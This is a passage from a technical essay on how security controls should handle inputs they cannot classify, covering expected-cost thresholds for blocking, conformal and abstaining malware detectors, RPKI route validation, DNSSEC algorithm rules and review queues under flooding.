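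Massacci's other example is the Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX that crashed on March 10, 2019. The pilots tried to raise the nose, and nine seconds later the anti-stall software, acting on faulty sensor readings, pushed it down again. Massacci compares this to a user who is refused administrator rights. The comparison is loose, because the software was not checking whether the pilots had permission, but the crash is still a clear case in which overriding a human was not a safe default.

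The argument probably also applies to some information. Refusing a doctor access to an unconscious patient's allergy record leaves both the doctor and the patient worse off.

Massacci doesn't conclude that machines should always obey. He imagines a pilot on the ground who could take over a troubled aircraft by satellite, but notes that nobody would want a terrorist to use the same link to crash it. He also observes that an American government catalogue of security measures includes an instruction to select an appropriate failure mode, such as fail-open or fail-closed, but no guidance on how to choose one.

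### A threshold for blocking

One way to choose is to compare expected costs. Let p be the probability that an unrecognised input is harmful, C the average cost of blocking a harmless input, and L the average loss from passing a harmful one. Blocking does damage only if the input is harmless, and passing only if it is harmful:

```
expected cost of blocking = (1 − p) × C
expected cost of passing  = p × L

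block if   p × L > (1 − p) × C
           p × (C + L) > C
           p > C / (C + L)
```

If C is $5 and L is $50,000, the threshold is 5/50,005, or about 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, an operator would have to check about 30,000 unrecognised inputs and find no harmful ones to show that p is below this threshold. If a miss is that expensive, it makes sense to block until somebody has done this.

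L is easy to overestimate, though. It is the average over all harmful inputs that pass, and many of these do no damage because the recipient deletes them or another control stops them. If one malicious message in 1,000 leads to a $50,000 incident and the rest do nothing, L is only $50 and the threshold rises to 9.1%.

The gateway from the first section cannot read 20,000 messages a day, of which 400, or 2%, are harmful. With C at $5, the best default depends on L:

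| Average loss L | Threshold | Daily cost of blocking unreadable mail | Daily cost of passing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0.01% | $98,000 | $20,000,000 |
| $245 | 2% | $98,000 | $98,000 |
| $50 | 9.1% | $98,000 | $20,000 |

An operator doesn't need a precise figure for L, only a view on whether it is above or below $245.

Applying different rules to different groups of unreadable messages can cost less than blocking or passing them all. Suppose all 400 harmful messages come from first-time senders, who also send 2,000 of the harmless ones. Then p is 400/2,400, or 17%, for first-time senders and zero for regular senders. With L at $50, blocking only the first-time senders costs $10,000 a day, half as much as passing everything. Holding messages until someone can inspect them would lower C, and therefore the threshold.

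One control may need different defaults for different failures, because the harmful share can be above the threshold in one failure and below it in another. With L at $300, the threshold is 1.6%. The gateway should then block unreadable attachments, because 2% of them are harmful, but deliver all mail if its scanner crashes, because only 1% of mail as a whole is harmful. The case for passing is stronger in a long crash, since a company that gets no mail for a day may lose far more than $5 per message.

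For Massacci's aircraft, C and L are about equal because refusing a genuine pilot and obeying a terrorist could each destroy the plane. The threshold is therefore around 50%, so the software should accept an override unless it is more likely than not to be hostile.

### When the attacker controls the numbers

A decision based on the threshold is only as reliable as the estimate of p, and an attacker may be able to change p. In the earlier model of repeated attempts, attackers moved to forms the gateway could not read because those got through. The table below uses that model with L at $50, so the threshold is 9.1%. Blocking all unreadable mail would cost $98,000 in every round.

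| Round | Harmful unreadable messages | Share of unreadable mail that is harmful (p) | Cost of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1% | $10,000 |
| 2 | 2,899 | 13% | $145,000 |
| 3 | 8,909 | 31% | $445,000 |
| 4 | 9,939 | 34% | $497,000 |

An operator who measured p in the first round would choose to pass, and would be wrong from the second round onwards.

Remeasuring p doesn't solve the problem, because p depends on which default the operator chooses. If the operator starts blocking in round two, attackers have no reason to keep sending unreadable messages, so p falls. Once it is below 9.1%, passing looks better by the same calculation, but if the operator switches back, the attackers return. The operator has to compare what p would be under each default once attackers have responded, which is much harder to estimate than its current value.

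Attackers can also cause the failure. Suppose that one web connection in a million is an attack with a revoked certificate and that 1% of revocation checks fail by accident. If failures had nothing to do with attacks, a failed check would leave p at one in a million. But an attacker who can block the check always will, so a million connections include about 10,000 accidental failures and one deliberate one. In general:

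```
p after a failed check = a / (a + (1 − a) × f)
a = share of connections that are attacks
f = share of harmless connections where the check fails
```

Here p is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the naive estimate. If accidental failures fell from 1% to 0.01%, p would rise to about 1 in 100. So when a check is more reliable, its failures are more suspicious and hard-fail blocks fewer harmless connections.

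Even then, hard-fail has a weakness that the formula omits. An attacker can make blocking do more harm by breaking the check for everyone at once. Langley expected this to happen to revocation servers, and the attack in Lappeenranta had that effect on the heating. So before choosing a default, a designer should ask what an attacker could gain by breaking the control. Failing open is dangerous if it would let an attack through, but failing closed is also dangerous if it would shut down a service that many people need. In that case, the safest choice may be to remove the dependency, as Firefox did by keeping its own record of revocations.

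### People who switch the control off

When a control blocks too much, people may also bypass it and lose the protection it already gave. During Cloudflare's November outage, some websites routed visitors around its network. In Krebs on Security (2025), Aaron Turner of IANS Research, a security advisory firm, estimated that several prominent sites had bypassed Cloudflare for about eight hours to stay available.

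The sites that left Cloudflare lost their firewall as well as their bot scores. If the bot module had failed open, they would have kept the firewall. Turner added that attackers could see from public internet records that the protection was gone. One company he worked with had a huge increase in logged activity and could not yet tell how much of it was malicious.

Turner's figure of eight hours is only his impression, and he did not report that any attack had succeeded. Cloudflare's systems were all back to normal less than six hours after the outage began, so if his estimate is right, some sites stayed unprotected for a while after they could have returned to Cloudflare. Other customers could not switch away at all, because they could not reach the settings they needed to change.

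The risk that staff will get the gateway switched off can outweigh the benefit of blocking unreadable mail. The gateway normally blocks 9,500 harmful messages a day, and blocking unreadable mail would raise this to 9,900. If the probability that annoyed staff get the whole gateway switched off is q, it would block (1 − q) × 9,900 harmful messages a day on average, which is fewer than 9,500 if q is more than about 4%.

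People usually override a control less drastically. They may add an exclusion to a detection rule, as the Sigma maintainers often did, or have a firewall read less of each request, as Cloudflare did. Such changes may be sensible, but each leaves something unchecked.

When users can click past a warning, they decide whether to override the block. People who see many false warnings tend to stop taking them seriously (warning fatigue). The Register (2012) reported that ordinary users typically ignore warnings about invalid certificates, though it gave no figures. With the invented numbers above, a browser that warned about every failed revocation check would give 10,000 false warnings for each correct one. Users would have good reason to learn to click past the warning, and would probably do so during the one real attack too.

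Operators can plan for the overrides they cannot prevent. Krebs also quotes Nicole Scott of the security company Replica Cyber, who advised companies to find out what they had bypassed during the outage, who had approved it, and whether any changes had become permanent. A planned override could switch off only the part causing trouble, record who did it, and expire after a few hours unless somebody renews it.

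## Giving the control a third verdict

Blocking by default stops some harmless inputs and passing by default lets some harmful ones through, because each policy treats all the inputs the control cannot classify alike. A third verdict, "unknown", lets the system send those inputs to a slower scanner or a person. When a trained classifier returns "unknown", researchers call it abstention or rejection.

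The program that calls the control has to handle the new verdict, or unknown inputs will pass like the unhandled −1 in MITRE's example. The control also needs a way to recognise inputs it cannot judge. This is usually easy for a rule-based scanner, which can detect that a file is encrypted or over its size limit. A trained classifier produces a score for anything it can read, so its developers have to decide which inputs count as unknown.

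### When to abstain

If a classifier's probabilities are accurate, Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, gives the best point at which to abstain. Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a correct label costs nothing, and abstaining costs d, which covers the reviewer's time and the delay. The classifier would choose the label with the highest probability, p_max, and be wrong with probability 1 − p_max:

```
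expected cost of choosing a label = 1 − p_max
cost of abstaining                = d

abstain if  1 − p_max > d
            p_max < 1 − d
```

If a review costs a tenth as much as an error, the classifier should abstain whenever its confidence is below 90%.

In security, the two kinds of error rarely cost the same. In the previous section, blocking a harmless input cost C, passing a harmful one cost L, and p was the probability that the input is harmful. Let R be the cost of a review that always finds the right answer. Review is then the cheapest choice if R is less than both p × L and (1 − p) × C:

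```
review if  R/L < p < 1 − R/C
```

With C at $5 and L at $245, the range depends on the cost of a review:

| Cost of a review | Pass if p is below | Review | Block if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.4% | 0.4% to 80% | 80% |
| $3 | 1.2% | 1.2% to 40% | 40% |
| $4.90 or more | 2% | never | 2% |

The rule fails if p is wrong. Suppose a classifier gives an unfamiliar type of file a 0.1% probability of being harmful, but 30% of such files are harmful. The rule passes the file at an expected cost of $73.50, although a review would have cost $1. Qwen3Guard made errors of this size on agent logs, and ReLU networks can make them far from their training data. Chow's rule picks out inputs whose predicted probability is ambiguous, and these may not include unfamiliar inputs.

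### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction doesn't need accurate probabilities. It compares each new input with past examples whose labels are known.

The developers set some labelled examples aside as a calibration set and train the classifier on the rest. They then choose a nonconformity score, which measures how badly an example fits a label. It could be the example's distance from the average example with that label, or 1 minus the probability the classifier assigns to that label.

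For a new file, the control calculates a p-value for each label. This is roughly the share of calibration examples with that label that fit it at least as badly as the new file does:

```
p-value = (1 + number of calibration examples with a score of s or more) / (n + 1)
s = the new file's score for the label
n = number of calibration examples with the label
```

Suppose there are 999 clean and 999 malicious calibration examples. If 11 of the clean ones fit "clean" at least as badly as the new file does, the file's p-value for "clean" is 12/1,000, or 1.2%. If 299 of the malicious ones fit "malicious" at least as badly as the file does, its p-value for "malicious" is 300/1,000, or 30%. The control drops every label with a p-value of 5% or less, so it keeps only "malicious".

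| Labels that remain | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Clean | Pass |
| Malicious | Block |
| Both | Unknown, because the file could be either |
| Neither | Unknown, because the file fits neither label |

This method limits how often the control passes a malicious file, provided the file is exchangeable with the 999 malicious examples, as if somebody had shuffled all 1,000 and drawn this one last. The file is then equally likely to have any rank from best fit to worst, so the chance that it is among the 50 worst is 5%. The control therefore drops "malicious" for at most 5% of such files and passes at most 5%. In general, if the control drops labels with p-values of ε or less, the correct label remains with a probability of at least 1 − ε. This guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, which produces more unknowns.

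Attackers break the exchangeability assumption when they write malware that differs from the old. The 5% limit then no longer applies, and the control may pass far more.

Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, consider conformal prediction unsuitable for malware for this reason, but use its p-values in a method called conformal evaluation. The classifier chooses a label as usual, then a separate program calculates the p-value for that label and rejects the file if the p-value is below a threshold. A low p-value suggests that the file differs from the training data, so it can help detect a broken assumption. The developers choose the thresholds by trying them on the calibration data. The method no longer has a guarantee for new malware, so the case for it depends on tests.

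### Malware detectors that can reject

Barbero and colleagues tested conformal evaluation on about 259,000 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They trained a classifier on the first year and tested it on each month of the next four. The table shows the average F1 over those four years for the apps that the classifier did not reject, across three versions of the method:

| Rejection method | F1 |
|---|---|
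| None | 0.41–0.48 |
| Low probability | 0.39–0.53 |
| Low p-value | 0.76–0.95 |

Rejecting apps with a low probability, as Chow's rule does, hardly helped. The same method worked much better on PDF files collected over five weeks, which changed little in that time.

In two of the three versions, the classifier would have missed all the malware among the apps rejected for a low p-value. But F1 leaves out correctly labelled harmless apps, so these scores don't show how many of them the method held back unnecessarily.

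P-values don't always add new information about a file. In another test, on Windows programs, Barbero and colleagues based the nonconformity score on the classifier's own probability. The p-values then ranked files with the same label in the same order as the probabilities would, so the improvement over probabilities probably came from better thresholds. A strange file that the classifier confidently labelled clean would still get a high p-value and pass.

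The network intrusion detector in *FIRCE* (Barrett, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the same weakness. Its nonconformity score is 1 minus the probability of the chosen label. Barrett and colleagues' preferred version had an F1 above 0.98 in all three tests on traffic from ten smart-home and similar devices. But the attacks were mostly attempts to overload a device, and *FIRCE* lists robustness against adversaries as an open problem.

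*DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a malware detector that can label an app harmless, label it malicious, or reject it without labelling it. When the researchers added the third option without a reward designed for it, the detector never rejected anything. They then rewarded it for rejecting apps it would have mislabelled and penalised it for rejecting apps it would have labelled correctly.

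The reward was a tenth of what the correct label would have earned, and the penalty was ten times as much. With these values, a detector with accurate probabilities would never reject an app, because one of the two labels would always score higher on average. The rejections therefore depend on what this detector happened to learn, not on a threshold like the one in Chow's rule.

McFadden and colleagues let the conventional classifiers reject as many apps as the new detector did. The detector still beat the best conventional classifier in 11 of 12 settings, by an average of 19 points of F1 on a scale of 100. The average gain was 33 points when the classifiers used 379 features of each app, but 4 points when they used 10,000.

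The detector's F1 was between 0.51 and 0.67. Barbero and colleagues reported higher scores on one of the same collections of apps, but with different features and more rejections. None of the conventional classifiers in the 2025 comparison used conformal p-values, so the comparison doesn't show which approach to rejection is better.

### Detecting unusual features or new inputs

Many other methods try to detect out-of-distribution inputs, which differ in source or kind from the training data. Most look for low confidence or unusual features (the numbers a classifier computes from an input before choosing a label).

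*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that no adjustment will make such methods reliable. A classifier trained to separate cats from dogs learns only the features that distinguish them. If an aeroplane shares some of those features, the classifier may confidently call it a cat. The aeroplane's features can look normal even though the picture is nothing like the training data.

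In one test, Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used its features to detect dogs. The training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats. Given one dog and one familiar picture, the method ranked the dog as more unusual only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Methods based on confidence also did badly. Across 14 larger networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted more than 92% of the examples from two unfamiliar collections. These methods can also reject familiar inputs, because a picture with several objects has no single right label and so gets low confidence.

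Better use of the features can only partly solve the problem. Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the original network's features to tell familiar from unfamiliar images. Its training data included examples of the unfamiliar images, an advantage no real control has. Even with features from the largest network, it put more than 5% of pairs in the wrong order.

Developers could instead train the classifier with a third label, "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with a network that learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly put bottles and cans under the third label, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. This suggests that a malware detector's third label would work best on files similar to those its developers had already thought of.

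The critique matters less if the aim is to avoid errors, because a control doesn't need to send an unfamiliar file for review if it would label it correctly anyway. Barbero and colleagues judged rejection by whether the labels that were not rejected were right, and found that it helped a lot. Li and colleagues also tested mostly images, and accept that these methods sometimes do reasonably well on standard tests. Still, their results are a good reason not to take a lack of rejections as evidence that all the inputs were familiar.

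### Internet routes without a record

Rule-based controls can define "unknown" more precisely. Two internet protocols do so, and both normally accept the inputs in question.

The internet consists of separate networks that announce to each other which blocks of addresses they can reach. A network can announce a block that belongs to someone else, by mistake or on purpose, and attract traffic meant for the holder. To prevent this, the holder can publish a signed record of which network may announce the block and how small a part of it that network may announce separately. In route origin validation, routers compare announcements with these records.

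Mohapatra, Scudder and colleagues (2013), in *BGP Prefix Origin Validation*, define three possible results. The treatments in the table follow the advice to network operators from Bush (2014), in *Origin Validation Operation Based on the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI)*:

| Result | Meaning | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | A record covers the block and matches the announcement | Prefer |
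| NotFound | No record covers the block | Use, but with a lower preference |
| Invalid | At least one record covers the block, but none matches | Drop, or give a very low preference |

The third result was necessary because holders would publish their records gradually. Huston and Michaelson (2012) explain in *Route Validation* that while only some holders have published records, a router cannot reliably call a route invalid just because no record covers it. If early adopters had blocked all such routes, they would have cut themselves off from most of the internet. Bush told operators to keep using NotFound routes "for a long time". According to a later draft from the IETF, an internet standards body, more than half of the world's routes are now Valid.

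When a holder publishes a record for a block, the default for announcements that don't match it changes from NotFound to Invalid. The holder can therefore get protection without waiting for everyone else to publish. But if a company publishes a record for a large block before customers who use parts of it have their own records, those customers' legitimate announcements can become Invalid.

Blocks without a record remain unprotected. The check also covers only the network at the start of a route, which an attacker can misstate, so both documents treat it mainly as protection against mistakes.

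NotFound can also mean that a router never checked the route, because Mohapatra and colleagues tell manufacturers to give unchecked routes this result too. In the mailing-list thread *deploying RPKI based Origin Validation*, a network operator named Mark recalled a worse default on some Cisco routers, which marked all routes learned from inside the operator's own network as Valid until Cisco fixed this in 2017. *Origin Validation Clarification* (Bush, 2018) attributes the problems with such products to confusion about which routes to check and whether to act on the results without the operator's instruction.

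### Signatures that a resolver cannot check

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into network addresses. The DNSSEC extension adds digital signatures so that a resolver, the server that looks up names for users, can detect forged answers. Each zone, a part of the system under one administrator, signs its own data. Its parent zone publishes a signed list of the algorithms the child zone uses.

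Under the standard, *DNSSEC Protocol Modifications* (Arends, 2005), a resolver that supports none of the listed algorithms should treat the zone as unsigned. Mekking quotes this rule in a presentation on unsupported algorithms. The user still gets an answer, but without DNSSEC protection. If the resolver supports a listed algorithm but the signature is missing or expired, it treats the answer as "bogus" and rejects it.

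This rule lets administrators adopt a new algorithm before every resolver supports it. If resolvers rejected unfamiliar algorithms, the first zones to switch would become unreachable for anyone with an older resolver.

Under the rule, a zone can also lose its protection without any change by its administrator. Mekking lists four old algorithms that BIND 9, a widely used DNS program, no longer supports. BIND 9 now treats a zone signed only with those algorithms as unsigned, even if all its signatures are correct. *DNSSEC Cryptographic Algorithm Recommendation Update Process* therefore recommends retiring algorithms gradually and not creating new keys for those being retired.

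An attacker might try to exploit the rule by removing signatures. Suppose a zone signs its data with two algorithms and a resolver supports only one of them. If the attacker removes the signatures that the resolver can check, only unsupported ones remain. According to IETF's *Multiple Algorithm Rules in DNSSEC* (2026), a draft that proposes changes to the signing rules, removing signatures must never turn a secure answer into an insecure one. The resolver should find the answer bogus, because the signed list shows that the answer should include a signature it can check.

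An attacker therefore cannot make a resolver treat a signed zone as unsigned just by tampering with an answer. Browsers with soft-fail revocation checks lacked this protection, and the mail gateway lacks it too, since anyone can encrypt an attachment. Accepting unrecognised inputs is much riskier when the sender can deliberately make them unrecognisable.

### What to do with unknown inputs

When a control returns "unknown", a person or another system still has to decide whether to let the item through. In the earlier example of reconciling counts, a gateway delivered 35,000 messages a day without scanning them. If it sent them all for human review instead, and each reviewer could check 400 a day, the company would need 88 reviewers.

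Checking software takes longer. McFadden and colleagues cite estimates that an average company can manually check 80 apps a day and that up to 10,000 a day are submitted to Google's app store. Barbero and colleagues' method rejected only about 26 apps a day, but their collection contained only about 140 a day. If it rejected 15% of 10,000 apps a day, a company would have 1,500 a day to check, almost 19 times its capacity.

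Most unknown inputs therefore need a cheaper treatment:

| Treatment | What happens to the input | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | The system holds it until somebody decides | Delays harmless inputs |
| Rescanning | A slower or different scanner checks it | Does not help if no scanner can read it |
| Reduced privileges | The user gets it in a restricted form | Some harm needs no privileges |
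| Allowlist | It passes if it is on a list of permitted inputs | An attacker may be able to imitate or take over something on the list |

A recipient who is waiting for a quarantined message can ask for it. But an attacker may have fooled that person, so the request should lead to a check instead of an automatic release.

Rescanning is useful only if something changes, such as a higher size limit, newer rules or a password from the recipient. A second scanner with the same limits would probably give the same result.

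Reduced privileges lower the loss from a mistake. For instance, the gateway could show an attachment as a picture, so that any program inside it cannot run. This would not stop a fake invoice, which does harm when somebody reads and pays it. Barbero and colleagues give a similar example for fake accounts on a website. Owners of accounts that a classifier confidently labels fake could have to prove their identity, while those whose "fake" label was rejected would only have to solve a CAPTCHA.

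An allowlist for mail might let a regular supplier send encrypted spreadsheets. Anything on the list passes by default again, so the entries should be narrow and expire. Mail that skips the quarantine should still be scanned, because an attacker might take over the supplier's account.

Allowlists can also determine which inputs need a closer look. kintsugi_core's *rules.rs*, part of a program that checks commands before a computer runs them, sorts commands into safe, catastrophic and ambiguous. It skips its more thorough analysis only if every character in the command is on a short list of harmless ones. A comment in the code explains that if the program used a list of dangerous characters instead, one omission could make a catastrophic command look safe. Commands too complex to analyse never count as safe.

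kintsugi_core also takes into account whether anyone is available to decide. It holds ambiguous commands if a person is present and denies them otherwise. In a third mode, which only notifies the user, it allows everything, including commands it has classed as catastrophic.

Combining treatments can make the work manageable. Suppose an allowlist covers 24,000 of the gateway's 35,000 unscanned messages, and a slower scanner can read 9,000 of the other 11,000. That leaves 2,000 for people to check, which takes five reviewers instead of 88.

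The reviewers' decisions can also serve as training data, which should reduce the number of unknown inputs later. McFadden and colleagues retrained their detector on the apps it had rejected, but in one setting it rejected only about seven a month, which provided little new training data. When they raised the number of labelled apps to 400 a month, the detector's F1 score rose from 0.59 to 0.74.

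### When someone floods the queue

Five reviewers can check 2,000 messages a day, which is just enough to keep up. If an attacker sends another 18,000 unreadable messages a day and the reviewers choose at random, they will check only one message in ten.

If the gateway releases messages that nobody has checked within a day, 90% of the harmful ones get through, so the control still fails open after a delay. If it keeps them, the backlog grows by 18,000 a day and most legitimate messages are stuck in it. If the reviewers hurry, they will probably miss more harmful messages.

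A flood also changes the calculation behind Chow's rule, which treats the cost of a review as fixed. That cost includes the delay, so it rises as the queue grows. With the figures above, once a review costs more than $4.90, abstaining is no longer worthwhile for any message, and the operator must again choose between passing and blocking.

Separate queues limit the damage. Suppose 1,200 of the 2,000 ordinary messages come from regular senders. If three of the five reviewers handle only those messages, a flood from new addresses will not delay them. Limiting how many messages each sender can have in the queue also helps, although an attacker with many addresses can get around the limit. If many of the messages are nearly identical, reviewers can check a few and apply the decision to the rest.

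The operator should set a limit on the queue's length, with an alarm, and decide in advance what happens beyond it. Releasing the excess would give attackers a reason to flood the queue. For mail, refusing the excess is often better. The gateway can do this while the sending server is still connected, with a message asking the sender to use a format the scanner can read. A genuine customer can usually resend in such a format, and an attacker who does so has to get past the scanner.
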